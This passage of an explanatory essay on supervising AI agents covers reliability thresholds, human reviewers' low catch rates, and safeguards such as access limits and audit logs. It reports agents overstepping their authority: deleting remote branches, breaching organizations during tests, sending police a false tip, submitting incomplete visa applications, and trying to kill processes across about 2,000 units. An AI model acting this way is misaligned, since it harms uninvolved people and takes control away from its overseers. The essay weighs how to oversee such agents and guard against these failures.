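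In their submission to NIST, the Princeton University researchers suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before an agent leaves its test environment. They also suggest that companies repeat the tests regularly, since a new version of a model can be less reliable than the old one, report failures as airlines do, and make sure they can undo an agent's actions. For unsupervised work in critical infrastructure, the researchers think agents will probably need to succeed 99.9 to 99.999% of the time, and in March 2026 they judged that no agent was close to that rate.

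They also find it implausible that agents will reach this level within a few years without research aimed specifically at reliability. Ord's 2025 model gives a somewhat more optimistic estimate. If horizons doubled every four months and every kind of failure shrank with that trend, agents would go from 50% success at a given task to this range in about three to five and a half years.

The proposal may expect too much of human reviewers. If a person catches one dangerous command in seven, an agent with a reviewer isn't much safer than one without, and it should have to meet almost the same standard. The Princeton researchers acknowledge that people still know little about how to design work shared between humans and agents. A company could address the problem by planting mistakes in the agent's work, measuring how many its reviewers find, and setting the required reliability accordingly.

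Another objection is that the harm a failure can do matters more than autonomy. An agent that suggests drug doses needs to be very reliable even if a doctor approves each one, while an unsupervised agent that sorts holiday photos does not. The Princeton proposal partly allows for this, because its minimum scores depend on the use. It also cites industrial safety standards that tie the permitted failure rate to the consequences. For example, Rabanser and colleagues give aviation's target as no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

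The required level can also be very hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, a company would need to test the agent on about 300,000 varied tasks without a failure. This might be feasible for refunds, which airlines process in large numbers, but not for unusual emergencies at a power station. The power station's operator would have to rely more on limiting what the agent can do.

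Regulators might adopt a stricter rule that requires a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer, TechRadar reports. The low catch rate in the company's permission experiment supports the argument. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to object, since its agents are more useful if they can run for hours without stopping. The evidence against approving every routine command also doesn't count against requiring approval for a few irreversible ones, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

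### Exceeding authority

Some of the most serious incidents happen when an agent is good at its task but does something nobody authorized. Anthropic distinguishes between an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared resource thinking it was only for testing, and overeager behavior, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. When asked to "clean up old branches" of a project, Claude once tried to delete branches on a remote server. This could have seemed to the agent like part of a thorough cleanup, but the user may have meant only the local branches.

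A success rate won't show whether an agent ignored a restriction, and a more capable agent may even score higher by ignoring one. On ShellBench, about one in ten runs that met every correctness criterion still failed on safety. Repeating the task to measure consistency doesn't help either, because an agent that exceeds its authority every time is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

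Clearer instructions can greatly reduce how often agents do more than the user asked. Playtech also describes *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 runs. When the researchers removed one sentence telling Claude Code to get the user's consent, the share of runs in which it overstepped rose from 0% to 17.1%. Across the study, Claude Code and two similar products overstepped in 5 to 28% of runs. A fourth, OpenHands, which asks for permission to continue, overstepped in at most 4.5%. These were test tasks, so the rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

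In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* mentions other incidents that Anthropic reported. In an internal test, Claude sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US government website. Each incident affected people or organizations that had no part in the work.

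OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the GPT-6.1 Sol used in ShellBench, because of this kind of behavior. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authority in a test designed after the Hugging Face attack. A good result on one such test therefore gives limited reassurance about how a model will behave in other situations, and even less about how the next model will behave.

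Supervising an agent that might exceed its authority is more like supervising an employee with access to the company's bank account than like proofreading. The employer limits each payment, requires a second signature above a certain amount and keeps a record that the employee can't change. None of these measures requires knowing in advance how the employee might go wrong. They also help against honest mistakes, which can do the same damage.

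### Rarer failures can do more harm

A more capable agent can cause more harm even if it fails less often, because people give it more work and more access. Suppose one agent makes a harmful mistake in one task in 1,000. A company gives it 1,000 small tasks a month, and each harmful mistake costs $1,000. Its successor makes such a mistake in one task in 10,000, so the company gives it 20,000 tasks a month and lets it manage contracts, where a mistake costs $50,000:

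| | Harmful mistakes per month | Cost of each | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Successor | 2 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The successor is ten times as reliable per task, but its expected harm is 100 times as large. The company may still be better off, because the successor does far more valuable work. But it would be a mistake for the company to relax its supervision just because the failure rate had fallen.

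Skill can also make a failure worse. A stronger agent may get around a restriction that would often stop a weaker one. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing system, which would have destroyed training work running on hundreds of chips, but the automated check stopped it. An agent that could only suggest commands for a person to type would probably have done much less damage before someone noticed.

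Mistakes can spread more widely when many agents work together or many companies use the same model. The Princeton University researchers warn that other agents can accept one agent's wrong output as a premise, which makes the original mistake hard to trace. A human accountant who misunderstands a tax rule affects a few dozen clients, but a model with the same misunderstanding could affect thousands of companies on the same day. A second model used to check the returns might approve them all if it shares the first model's errors.

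More capable models may also be safer. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent leading models break rules much less often than older ones, and that most of the remaining violations do little harm. If the rate of serious violations falls faster than companies expand agents' access, total harm could fall. But companies base that access partly on ordinary success rates, which can rise quickly and are weak evidence about rare accidents.

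Supervision is therefore necessary whether general AI is near or far, although the work will differ. If general AI is far off, people will have to keep checking for ordinary mistakes such as wrong refunds and missed appointments. If it is near, they will increasingly have to supervise agents whose mistakes they seldom see, doing work that few people could do themselves. Limits on agents' access and good backups will help in both cases, because they don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake in time.
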